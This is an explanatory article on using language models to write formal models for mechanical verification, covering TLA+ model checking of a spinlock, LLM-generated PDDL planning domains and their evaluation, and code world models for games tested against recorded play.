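# Using language models to write formal environment models for mechanical verification

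## What a formal model of an environment is and what checking it proves

A formal model describes, in a language with exact rules, the states a system can be in and the steps that take it from one state to another. The system may be a sliding-tile puzzle, a card game, a database that runs on several machines, a company's refund rules or a chemical plant. When a program or an AI agent acts inside the system, researchers call the system its environment. Each expression in the model has a single meaning, so a computer can work out the consequences. For example, it can check whether two customers could ever book the same seat under every possible sequence of events, including those nobody thought to test.

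Checking every possible execution matters most when several things happen at once. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) counts a program as correct only if every possible execution has the properties its designers want. He admits that this may seem unreasonably strict, but justifies it by the enormous number of different orders in which concurrent processes can take their steps. Testing tries only a tiny fraction of these orders, so a program that has run well for years can start to fail when a small change in the hardware produces a new one.

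A formal model is usually written as a transition system. *Model Checking* (Merz, 2001) defines one as a set of states, a subset of those states in which the system may start, a set of actions, and a relation that specifies which states each action can lead to from each state. A state assigns a value to every variable. A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in a starting state and follows the relation at each step. If the system halts, the run repeats its last state forever.

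### A lock and two threads

A lock stops two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) from running the same section of code at once, such as the line that updates a bank balance. In a spinlock, the simplest kind, a thread that fails to get the lock keeps trying until it succeeds. *SYSMOBENCH* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI-written formal models, shows a simplified spinlock from the Asterinas operating system next to a formal model of that code. An AI agent wrote the model in TLA+, a specification language for concurrent and distributed systems.

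The formal model has two variables. One says whether the lock is free or taken. The other gives each thread's position: idle, trying, spinning or locked, where "locked" means that the thread holds the lock. At the start the lock is free and every thread is idle. Three actions can follow:

- StartLock moves an idle thread to trying.
- Acquire applies to a thread that is trying or spinning. If the lock is free, the thread takes it and moves to locked, all in one step. Otherwise the thread goes to spinning.
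- Unlock frees the lock and sends the thread that held it back to idle.

This model omits most of the real code. Under the benchmark's instructions, the writer leaves out debug formatting and the details of how the programming language releases the lock automatically, but keeps the lock and unlock operations, the retrying, and the instruction that tests and changes the lock variable. Such a choice is an abstraction. Lamport illustrates the idea with a planet that astronomers treat as a single point with a mass, a position and a momentum. The point mass is useful for planning a spacecraft's trajectory but not for predicting the planet's weather, so whether an abstraction is good depends on the question it is used to answer.

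We want to check whether two threads can ever hold the lock at the same time. "At most one thread is at locked" is a property, a precise statement that should hold of the system's behaviour. Specifically, it is an invariant, a property that must be true in every state the formal model can reach. Two threads with four positions each and a lock with two values give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, but the state space, the set of states that the formal model can reach from its starting states, is smaller.

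While the lock is free, each thread is idle, trying or spinning, which makes nine combinations. The two threads can't both be spinning, because a thread begins to spin only while the other holds the lock, and a thread that releases the lock goes to idle. That leaves eight combinations. While the lock is taken, either thread can hold it and the other is idle, trying or spinning, which gives six more. The state space therefore has 14 states, and no state has both threads holding the lock.

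TLC, the most widely used model checker for TLA+, does this count mechanically. It begins with the starting state, applies every possible action, keeps each new state and repeats until it finds no new states. If a state violates the invariant, TLC returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led there. Checking the same 14 states also shows that the threads are never all stuck spinning, which is a second item on the benchmark's list. Adding a third thread raises the number of combinations from 32 to 128, and this growth is why model checkers handle only small instances.

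### Safety, liveness and proof

Mutual exclusion is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that a thread that asks for the lock gets it. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) distinguishes the two by how a run can violate them. A run violates a safety property at a particular point, but no finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. A counterexample to liveness therefore has to be an endless run, which a model checker presents as a path that ends in a loop.

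The spinlock has such a loop. Thread 1 holds the lock while thread 2 spins. Thread 1 then releases the lock and takes it again before thread 2 retries, and this can repeat forever. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019) warn in *Locks*, a chapter of an operating systems textbook, that simple spinlocks don't guarantee that a waiting thread will ever get the lock. To rule the loop out, the writer of a formal model can add a fairness assumption. Weak fairness, the assumption that a step that stays possible must eventually occur, is not enough, because thread 2's chance to take the lock disappears each time thread 1 takes it. Strong fairness, the assumption that a step that becomes possible again and again must eventually occur, is enough. Checking the formal model cannot establish whether the real scheduler behaves that way.

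Properties also need to be chosen carefully, because checking a poorly chosen one may show little about the system. The SysMoBench list for the spinlock includes the liveness property that the system eventually reaches a state in which all threads are idle. Taken literally, this is true from the start, because all threads begin idle. Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that a bare "eventually" is usually too weak to be a good property of a system. The stronger version, "again and again all threads are idle", fails even for a working lock, since two threads can overlap their requests so that one is always waiting.

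Checking the model with two threads also doesn't prove mutual exclusion for fifty. The standard way to prove it for any number of threads is induction over steps, which shows that a statement is true at the start and that no action can make it false. Mutual exclusion alone is too weak a statement for this induction. Suppose the lock is free, thread 1 is at locked, and thread 2 is trying. Only one thread is at locked, but thread 2's next step breaks the invariant. This state is unreachable, but the induction has to cover it unless the statement excludes it. A stronger statement works: *the number of threads at locked is 1 when the lock is taken and 0 when it is free*. This is true at the start. StartLock and a failed Acquire change neither the number nor the lock, a successful Acquire changes the number from 0 to 1 and the lock from free to taken, and Unlock reverses both changes. Mutual exclusion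 therefore holds for any number of threads.

Such a statement is an inductive invariant. Lamport observes that every true invariant follows from an inductive one, and that people learn to find it only with practice. Software can check the finished proof line by line, but he judges that writing proofs for a machine takes more time than engineers generally have. Most engineers settle for model checking a few small instances and use their judgement about the rest.

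### The same check on broken code

Now split Acquire in two. A thread first reads the lock and, if it is free, moves to a new position, "about to write". In a later step it marks the lock as taken and moves to locked. Mutual exclusion fails after six steps:

| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | idle | idle | free |
| 1. Thread 1 starts | trying | idle | free |
| 2. Thread 2 starts | trying | trying | free |
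| 3. Thread 1 reads | about to write | trying | free |
| 4. Thread 2 reads | about to write | about to write | free |
| 5. Thread 1 writes | locked | about to write | taken |
| 6. Thread 2 writes | locked | locked | taken |

Programmers do write this bug. The first lock that *Locks* presents tests a flag on one line and sets it on the next, and an interrupt between the two lines lets both threads enter the critical section. A hardware instruction that tests and sets the flag in one indivisible operation fixes this. Asterinas uses such an instruction, so the one-step Acquire models it accurately.

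TLC still explores 14 states and finds no violation when the same TLA+ text is paired with the textbook's faulty code. The formal model does in one step what the code does in two, so the check passes even though the code is broken.

A model checker can show whether a property holds in the formal model, but not whether the model matches the world. Software engineers make a similar distinction between verification and validation, which Katoen's *Introduction to Model Checking* describes as "building the thing right" and "building the right thing". Verifying a formal model means checking that a property holds in every run it allows, while validating it means finding out whether it describes the system its writer had in mind. *With an Open Mind* (Artho, Hayamizu and colleagues, 2013) calls it a common fallacy to think that an exhaustive check which finds no defects has proved the system correct.

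A formal model can allow runs that the real system cannot produce, or leave out runs that it can. A model that allows every run of the real system, and perhaps more, is an over-approximation. Any bad run of the system is then also a run of the model, so a safety property that holds in the model also holds in the system. However, checking the model can produce false alarms. For example, a two-step formal model of the Asterinas lock would yield the six-step run in the table, which the real hardware never permits. Someone has to examine the alarm and dismiss it, which is tedious and sometimes difficult. If the model leaves out runs that the system can produce, a bad run may be among them, and checking the model will not reveal it.

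In practice, formal models tend to be too wide in some places and too narrow in others. Merz shows this with the Needham-Schroeder protocol, an exchange of three encrypted messages by which two parties convince each other of their identity. Its flaw went unnoticed for some 17 years. His model is wide in that it lets the attacker intercept messages, replay them and assemble new ones, even ones that make no sense. The model checker SPIN finds the attack in a fraction of a second. The model is narrow in that it has only three participants, the honest ones take part in a single exchange each, and the attacker can store only one message. It would therefore miss an attack that mixes several exchanges. After Merz repairs the second message, SPIN confirms all the properties, but he notes that this does not prove the protocol correct.

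Artho and colleagues used a formal model of a Java networking library to generate tests for a new implementation of the library, and found that their model was too narrow. It left out some of the forbidden calls that a program can make after closing a connection, so the tests missed a defect that appeared in one such sequence. The model also stopped at the first error, although a real connection usually keeps working after a forbidden call. The researchers attributed this to a human habit of thinking only as far as the critical operation.

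The narrowest formal model is one that does nothing. If the spinlock's threads could never leave idle, mutual exclusion would hold only vacuously. Lamport recommends a simple test for this problem, which is to have the model checker check whether "no thread ever holds the lock" is an invariant. The check should fail, and for the spinlock it does, after a start and an acquire. People also review the formal model by hand or compare it with recorded runs of the real system. Lamport points out that accuracy has no formal definition, because a formal model is accurate when it matches what its writers intend, and nobody can define that intent in a formula.

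### Languages, and who does the writing

Writers choose a language to suit the system. Planning languages list the conditions each action requires and the facts it changes. TLA+ and similar languages describe concurrent processes using variables and atomic steps. Timed automata add clocks to states and transitions, and hybrid automata also add quantities that change continuously, such as temperature. Logical constraints specify what must be true of a case, such as an insurance claim, and a solver searches for a case that breaks a rule. A formal model can also be ordinary executable code, written as a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Such code is easy to run but harder to check exhaustively.

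In all of these, writing the model has been the bottleneck. There is little doubt about the benefit, since Amazon Web Services has reported that TLA+ exposed subtle bugs in its storage services DynamoDB and S3, as *ALIAS* (2026) recounts. But SysMoBench estimates that a formal model of a real system takes months to years of expert work. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 34 papers, names two barriers to wider use: few engineers have the expertise, and those who have it still need a lot of time. A language model that writes the formal model from source code or plain English would lower both barriers.

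Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) describe *Specula*, a system of coding agents that write TLA+ specifications from source code. They report that an agent now produces a good specification in seconds, while their earlier specifications of the coordination service ZooKeeper and of Asterinas took months. They also find that, without further guidance, AI often makes the two errors just described, omitting important behaviour and allowing states the system never reaches, and that both often occur in the same model. The papers that Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed similarly suggest that language models do well on syntax but poorly on meaning.

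Checking also takes time. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) studies how computers can share temporary ownership of a resource without writing to disk. Language models wrote much of its TLA+ and machine-checked proofs, and its author reviewed and rewrote that output line by line over months. One full run of the checks takes more than 40 hours on a four-core server, most of it spent searching through billions of states.

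## Planning domains written from text

Planning puzzles are among the most closed environments that language models formalize. Nothing changes unless someone acts, each action has only one possible outcome, and the whole state is visible. Researchers usually describe these environments in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A program called a planner then searches for a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal.

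A PDDL description consists of a domain file and a problem file. The domain file contains the general rules. It defines the actions and declares predicates, which are statements about objects that can be true or false, such as "the robot is holding this key". The problem file describes one case by listing its objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. A state is the set of facts true at a given moment. Every action has a precondition, which lists the facts that must be true for the action to happen, and effects, which list the facts it adds and deletes. If action a is possible in state s, it removes the facts in del(a), then adds those in add(a), and leaves all other facts unchanged, so the next state is (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

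This is the same kind of transition system as the spinlock. A planner searches it much as a model checker would, but the path it returns is a plan to carry out rather than evidence of a bug.

### A door that opens without a key

The action below lets a robot unlock a room. It is shortened from an example in *TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?here ?room ?k)
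  :precondition (and (robot-in ?here) (next-to ?here ?room)
                     (locked ?room) (fits ?k ?room) (holding ?k))
  :effect (and (open ?room) (not (locked ?room))))
```

Suppose the robot is in a hall. The office next door is locked, and its key is in the kitchen across the hall. The goal is for the robot to be in the office. The planner finds five steps: go to the kitchen, pick up the key, return to the hall, unlock the office, and go in.

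Suppose a language model wrote this action and left out `(holding ?k)`. The file still parses, and the planner returns a plan with two steps, unlocking the office and going in. A plan validator, such as the widely used VAL, replays the plan and confirms that each precondition holds and that the goal is true at the end. It accepts the plan because it takes the preconditions from the same faulty file. A real robot couldn't unlock the door because it wouldn't be holding the key. If the key were inside the office, the goal would be impossible to reach, but the planner would still return the same two steps.

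In planning, a formal model that allows too much is a worse problem than one that allows too little. The reverse is true when checking a safety property, because a model that allows too much only raises false alarms. A planner needs just one path to the goal, and a missing precondition adds paths that do not exist in the real environment. An unnecessary precondition removes real paths, but the planner then often finds no plan, which makes the error easier to notice.

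Language models sometimes omit necessary conditions from the actions they define. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) analyses errors that OpenAI's o3-mini made in ALFWorld, a simulated household. In one case, the model left out the condition that the robot must be holding an object before putting it somewhere. Such errors also appeared in successful runs, where the plan did not expose them.

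### One action at a time

In 2023 language models were poor planners. Asked directly for plans, GPT-4 solved 15% of a set of household tasks and none of a set of delivery tasks. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4 write the domain and used a planner to search for plans. They guessed that a language model would be better at describing what an action requires and changes than at searching for a long sequence of actions.

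GPT-4 wrote one action at a time. Each prompt contained instructions, two sample actions from a block-stacking puzzle, a description of the domain, a short description of the action, and a list of the predicates defined so far, which started empty. For each action, GPT-4 returned the parameters, the precondition, the effects and any new predicates, each with an explanation in English. The program added the new predicates to the list so that later actions could reuse them. Reuse matters because if one action makes "holding" true and another requires "carrying", the planner treats the two predicates as unrelated, even if they are meant to describe the same thing.

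After GPT-4 had written the last action, the program went through all the actions again with the full list of predicates. This second pass helps add conditions that GPT-4 had no reason to include earlier. For instance, GPT-4 may not account for a cupboard being closed until the action for opening furniture has introduced a predicate for that.

The researchers then used VAL to find syntax errors and gave its messages to GPT-4 to correct them. They relied on people to find errors of meaning. GPT-4 translated each action back into English so that users who could not read PDDL could comment on it, then revised the PDDL based on their comments. One comment was that an item cannot be picked up after it has been mashed.

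To count the errors, graduate students who knew PDDL marked everything that needed changing:

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and facts in the corrected actions | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5 Turbo errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | over 218 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | over 94 |

Of GPT-4's 59 errors, 3 were syntactic and 56 were factual. For example, its action for picking up an object from a piece of furniture didn't account for another object being stacked on top. The low error counts for Logistics and Tyreworld probably overstate its ability, since both are old competition domains whose files are widely available online. Hu and colleagues later gave GPT-4 the first 20 tokens of various domain files and measured how much of the rest it reproduced. The average contamination rate was 0.47 for domains from earlier studies, including this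 one, and 0.04 for their own collection.

GPT-4 eventually corrected all 59 errors. The 56 factual ones took 59 messages, because a user had to repeat one and GPT-4 introduced two new errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't fix them all. With the corrected domains, the planner Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of 27 Household tasks and all 21 Logistics tasks, and every failure came from GPT-4 mistranslating the user's goal into PDDL. These rates are a large improvement on 15% and 0%, but they depended on people reviewing 41 actions. Before the review, the Household file had about one error for every five parameters and facts.

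*Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues, 2024) automated more of the review. GPT-4 wrote the domain in JSON, which is far more common in training data than PDDL. A program then checked for inconsistencies such as undeclared parameters, and GPT-4 corrected them in a loop. Finally, a planner tested whether the goal was reachable. This worked for simple domains, but the goal remained unreachable in four of five runs on Tyreworld.

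The faulty unlock action would pass all of these checks except the last, which lists the actions that the plan never uses. That list would include "pick up", and an alert reader might wonder why a robot that unlocks doors never needs to pick up a key. But the correct five-step plan also leaves some actions unused, such as putting the key down, so an unused action is only a hint of an error.

### Measuring correctness

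The weakest measure is whether the file parses, and the next weakest is whether a planner finds a plan. The faulty door example passes both. Researchers who have a reference file, written or checked by an expert, can compare the generated file with it in more detail.

Component-wise F1 compares them piece by piece. For a precondition, precision is the share of generated facts that appear in the reference, recall is the share of reference facts that the language model generated, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The faulty action has four of the five facts and no wrong ones, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. In the original version of the action, which has ten facts, the same omission would give an F1 of 0.95. An action can therefore have a high F1 and still make every plan through a locked door worthless.

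Hu and colleagues used this measure on a much wider range of domains than earlier studies. They collected 1,801 PDDL files and filtered them down to 103 domains, 101 of which form the test set. Computer science graduates then described each domain in English. The descriptions define the predicates and explain roughly what each action does but omit the preconditions and effects, so the language model has to infer, for example, that unlocking requires holding the key.

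DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, performed best of 16 language models. On the first attempt, 72.3% of its files parsed, and its average F1 for preconditions was 57.6 out of 100. After up to three rounds of syntax feedback, 89.1% parsed and the F1 rose to 65.0. These averages seem to count a file that fails to parse as zero. If so, the average among files that parsed fell from about 80 to about 73, which means the files that parsed only after feedback had less accurate preconditions than those that parsed on the first attempt.

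The researchers also checked by hand the 101 domains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) wrote after seeing two worked examples. They judged 24 correct and found syntax errors in 12 and errors of meaning in 65. About a tenth of the errors of meaning were differences in wording that changed nothing, so the count slightly overstates the failures. More than half of the errors of meaning were omissions, mostly missing or wrong preconditions and effects. Scores rose when the descriptions spelled out the preconditions and effects. Without worked examples, Claude's first-attempt F1 for preconditions rose from 37.4 to 53.3, so part of the difficulty is guessing rules that the descriptions leave out.

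A language model was little help in finding errors of meaning in planning domains. Hu and colleagues asked one to review domains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, and their prompt included an example of such an error, a door that can be unlocked without a key. The reviewing model was right 55.0% of the time, close to chance, and caught only 45% of the errors.

The strictest comparison is equivalence, which requires that two files describe the same planning problem. Equivalence is hard to check because the same goal can be written in many ways. With three blocks, adding "a is on the table" to the goal "b is on a and c is on b" changes nothing, because the goal already implies it. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, solve this for problem files that share a domain. Their algorithm turns the starting facts and the goal into graphs, with a node for every object and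 every fact. It adds to the goal every fact that must be true in all reachable goal states, then looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two files' graphs identical. They prove that the algorithm is always correct, but adding the implied facts requires hand-written rules for each domain, and they wrote rules for only three.

Planetarium pairs 145,918 text descriptions of planning problems with reference problem files. The language model receives the description and the domain file, and only has to write the problem file. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, wrote files that parsed in 96.1% of cases and described a solvable problem in 94.4%, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. Google's Gemma 2 27B, also from 2024, did best, with 34.2% equivalent after further training on the task.

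That gap of about 70 points overstates how often GPT-4o misunderstood the text. Two of the three domains do not use object types, but the language models kept declaring them, probably because their training data included other versions of the same puzzles. Accuracy rises considerably when the comparison ignores types. Declaring a type that the domain lacks is an error, but a less harmful one than pursuing the wrong goal.

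*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 13,203 of these pairs, and the best, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, reached about 32%. The Llama models failed badly at a different task, writing single actions, largely because they wrote `:preconditions` where PDDL requires `:precondition`. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) reports the same error in open models, and finds that GPT models make far fewer syntax errors but still get the meaning wrong. Errors of meaning, such as a missing fact, are harder to detect and train away than a stray letter.

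*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, still cites the range of 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that writing the specification is the bottleneck. Both figures are for language models from 2024.

### Results from 2026

Newer language models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) accept a problem file only if it parses, fits the domain, yields a plan that VAL confirms, and passes a second language model's check against the text. They ran most of their experiments on the small GPT-4.1 mini and some on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With all three models, the files often passed these checks, but their agreement with the reference varied much more, especially in PDDL 2.1, a version of the language with durations and numbers. Disagreement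 with the reference does not always mean an error, because for many of the domains the researchers could only compare the files fact by fact, which penalises a goal that leaves out something obvious.

Another way to test a domain is to run its plans in a separate simulator. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes both PDDL files from a loose description, calls a parser and a planner whenever it chooses, and revises its work. The simulator, which the agent never sees while writing, then executes the plan. The agent solved 89.6% of 106 problems in four domains. Earlier PDDL methods, as adapted by the researchers, solved at most 45.3%, and language models that planned directly solved 74.5%.

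The agent also has a reviewer, a language model that is given the text and the plan but not the PDDL. It can detect, for example, that a plan moves a ring from underneath another ring. Judging a concrete plan may well be easier than judging a list of preconditions, a task the reviewer in Hu and colleagues' experiment did poorly.

The simulator would catch the faulty door because it would not unlock the office, but it would miss the error if the robot started with the key in its gripper. Laule and colleagues therefore do not claim that their domains are equivalent to the originals. A domain that nobody has formalised before has neither a simulator nor a reference file.

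Users can also supply their own test plans, some of which must work and some of which must fail at a particular step. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) study how to repair a domain that fails such tests. They used 12 competition domains with preconditions and effects added or removed at random. A symbolic method, which uses no language model, finds the smallest set of edits that passes every test. Its edits score an F1 of 0.49 against those that would restore the original domain. GLM 5.2, an open-weight language model from June 2026, scores 0.87 without seeing the tests, where GPT-4o had scored 0.38. But GLM's repairs pass only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in one domain. The best pass rate for a language model that saw the tests was 92%.

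The door example shows why the two methods fail differently. Suppose one test says that the robot can't unlock the office straight away, and another says that the five-step plan works. At least two single edits satisfy both tests. One requires the robot to be holding the right key. The other requires only that its gripper not be empty, which would let it open the office while holding the wrong key. The symbolic method has no basis for choosing between them. A language model can use the names "unlock" and "key" and will probably choose the first, but its edits aren't guaranteed to pass the tests. It would make sense to have the language model propose repairs and a program reject those that fail.

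*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) adds landmarks as another source of feedback. Landmarks are facts that every plan must make true at some point. Holding the key is a landmark of the office problem, so a domain that lets the robot get in without the key is wrong.

The highest scores of 2026 are for the narrower task of translating only goals into PDDL. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) comes from a company that tests video games and wanted its testers to be able to state goals in plain English. Colleagues wrote 90 goals for eight domains, and more than half of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the correct response to those was to say so. Six language models from 2025 got between 92%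 and 96% right, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about three goals ahead of the last-placed model. The most common error, made 18 times across the six models, was to write a goal for something the domain could not express. The models also refused expressible goals 9 times. The first error is more dangerous because the planner then pursues something the tester did not ask for.

A goal is easier to translate than a domain. The prompt already contains the domain and the list of objects, so the language model chooses from an existing vocabulary instead of inventing one. The tester has also stated the goal, whereas people who describe a door rarely mention that opening it requires holding a key. A goal is short enough to check at a glance, and an error in it affects only one plan.

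An error in one of a domain's actions can spoil every plan that uses that action, and a domain has many more places where errors can occur. If a language model got each action right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would write all 22 actions of Guan and colleagues' Household domain correctly only about a third of the time. Balyo and colleagues have an expert write the domain once for hundreds of tests and revise it only after major changes to the game.

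## Game rules written as code

The planning puzzles had a single actor, no chance events and no hidden information. Backgammon adds dice and an opponent, and gin rummy adds cards that only one player can see. For games like these, researchers have language models write the rules in an ordinary programming language, usually Python. The resulting program is called a code world model, and a planner can use it to try out moves before making them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of world models for AI agents, distinguishes this approach from asking a language model to predict what happens next. With a code world model, the language model only writes the program, which then makes the predictions.

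Most games have too many states to compare the generated program with the real rules in every one. Researchers therefore compare the two on a sample of recorded games, and how much a passed test shows depends on which games are in the sample.

### From a rulebook to a program

At Google DeepMind, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games played with random legal moves. Gemini then wrote Python functions that answer five questions about any state:

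- Whose turn is it?
- Which moves are legal?
- What state does a given move lead to?
- What can each player see?
- What reward does each player get?

All the functions are deterministic. Luck enters through an extra player called "chance", whose moves are the dice rolls and the card deals.

Another program turned every recorded step into unit tests, or small automatic checks. In tic-tac-toe, a test loads a recorded board, plays the recorded move and compares the new board, legal moves, observations and rewards with the record. Transition accuracy is the share of these tests that the generated code passes. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and rewrote the code, until transition accuracy reached 1.0 or Gemini reached its limit of about 500 calls. The program kept several versions of the code and tended to choose for repair those that passed many tests or had been repaired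 few times, so it could abandon a version that repairs were not improving.

The agent chose moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game and runs more simulations for moves that have turned out well so far. It ran 1,000 simulations per move, all on the generated code.

Hidden cards complicate the search, because it needs a full state to start from. Gemini also wrote an inference function, which takes what one player has seen and done. It returns a complete history of the game, including hidden deals, that could have produced those observations and actions. A test replays this history through the generated code and checks that the player would have seen the same things. Passing the test shows that the history is possible, but not how likely it is.

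### Results on ten games

Lehrach and colleagues invented four of their ten games so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. They measured accuracy on 10,000 steps from fresh games, some played at random and some by tree search on the true rules. The agent then played 200 games against each opponent, moving first in half of them. The opponents included Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly and the same kind of tree search running on the true rules. The table gives wins and losses, or average payoffs where a game has no simple winner.

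| Game | Transition accuracy | Against Gemini | Against search on the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5–0, 195 draws | 200 draws |
| Connect Four | 100% | 200–0 | 97–103 |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 200–0 | 15–185 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 182–17 | 125–75 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 100% | 200–0 | 67–60 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 100% | 166–26 | 17–10 |
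| Hand of war (new, hidden information) | 98.1% | 68–118 | 51–133 |
| Bargaining (hidden information) | 98.3% | 8.9 to 4.0 | 7.8 to 5.4 |
| Leduc poker (hidden information) | 99.8% | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Gin rummy (hidden information) | 74.6% | +122 | −116 |

The agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games, but many of its wins were by forfeit. The arena did not tell players which moves were legal, and a player who tried an illegal one lost. Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon, 189 of the 200 games of generalized chess and nearly every game of gin rummy. These results show that generated code is good at keeping an agent within the rules, but they are weaker evidence of how well the agent plays.

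The last column is a better test of the code, because both sides search the same way. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two sides as similarly good in the five games without hidden information, which is fair for four of them. In backgammon, however, the agent lost 185 of 200 games for unclear reasons, even though its code had mispredicted only about one step in 1,500.

Hand of war was the one game the agent lost to Gemini. In 50 of its 118 losses, it forfeited by crashing or making an illegal move. Although the agent's code was 98% accurate on transitions and 94% accurate on inference, it lost more often than it won against a player that moved at random.

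Hidden information made the code harder to write. In gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages, Gemini used all its calls but reached only 75% accuracy on transitions and 54% on inference. These figures come from the easier setting, where the recorded games include the hidden cards. When the records contained only what one player saw, inference accuracy on new games fell to 10% in gin rummy and from 100% to 67% in Bargaining.

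Repair also matters a great deal. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, write programs for seven games, each in one attempt without feedback. The programs passed 98% of the checks on structure, such as whether the code compiles, but only 34% of the checks on whether it follows the game's rules and 14% of those on hidden information. Another language model wrote the rule checks, and some may be wrong, but the gap is too large for such errors to explain much of it. The results for planning files were similar, with syntax much easier to get right than meaning.

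### One missing rule

Lehrach and colleagues accepted a program once it reproduced a few random games perfectly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested whether such a program is good enough to plan with, using language models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family and a test of about 40 random games.

For small games with complete rules, the generated program was usually correct. In tic-tac-toe, a comparison of a generated program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable states found no difference that would affect a planner. In larger games, only a sample of states could be checked, but the programs that passed the test were also right in almost every state that tree search visited.

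The test can mislead only if some rule rarely matters in random play and often matters in skilled play. Such rules turned out to be hard to find. In Connect Four, any rule that a planner could exploit also came up regularly when both sides moved at random. Aguilar Martín found what he needed in the generalized chess of Lehrach and colleagues, which is played on a board of five squares by five and ends when one side captures the other's general. Random players tend to lose their generals early. Skilled players manoeuvre for much longer, and many of their games reach the limit of 100 moves, at which point the game is a draw. He changed this so that the player with more pieces wins:

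```
if moves_played == 100:
    if pieces[0] > pieces[1]: return [1, -1]
    if pieces[1] > pieces[0]: return [-1, 1]
    return [0, 0]
```

A program without the new rule has only the first and last of these lines. The rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. Games between skilled players reached the move limit 43% of the time in one measurement and 28% in another.

To measure how much the missing rule affects play, Aguilar Martín wrote both versions by hand, differing only in that rule. He then ran 2,400 games between two planners that had the rule and 2,400 in which one planner lacked it. Counting a draw as half a win, a planner with the rule scored 0.495 against another that had it, while the planner without it scored 0.404. The missing rule therefore lowered the score by 0.091, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.065 to 0.117.

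Leaving out the rule that decides the winner when a game reaches the move limit with unequal pieces barely lowers a program's measured accuracy. Such states make up less than 1% of those a planner visits, so the program is still at least 98% accurate on the visited states, but its few errors are about who has won.

The hand-written version isolates the effect but does not show that language models produce such programs. To test this, Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4 mini write the game 20 times from a rulebook that left the rule out. In ten cases, the recorded games happened to include one that the rule had decided, and none of those programs reached 100% accuracy. Nine of the other ten did, but they scored 0.345 on average, 0.154 below an even match, probably because they also had other small faults. With the complete rulebook, all 20 programs reached 100% accuracy and scored 0.471.

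Random testing caught the missing rule whenever the sample included a case where the rule applied. Aguilar Martín constructed this example deliberately, so it is not evidence of how often real games contain such a rule.

### How many games a test needs

The chance of missing a rule is easy to calculate. Call the share of random games in which the rule shows itself its rarity, r, so that a smaller r means a rarer rule. One random game fails to show the rule with probability 1 − r, and N independent games all fail to show it with probability (1 − r)^N. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the play cost to get the expected harm, which he calls danger:

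danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N

With a rarity of 2.5% and a play cost of 0.091, the formula gives:

| Random games in the test | Chance of missing the rule | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 0.080 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

Lehrach and colleagues recorded five games. They also supplied full rulebooks, so the rules did not have to be inferred from the recorded games alone. Only fresh games count towards N, so rerunning a repaired program on the same 40 games does not increase it.

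The danger is an average over all possible test samples. A program that has already passed without the rule has the full play cost of 0.091, however large the test was. About 180 games are enough to bring the chance of missing this rule below 1%, but a rarer rule that shows up in one random game in 10,000 would need about 46,000.

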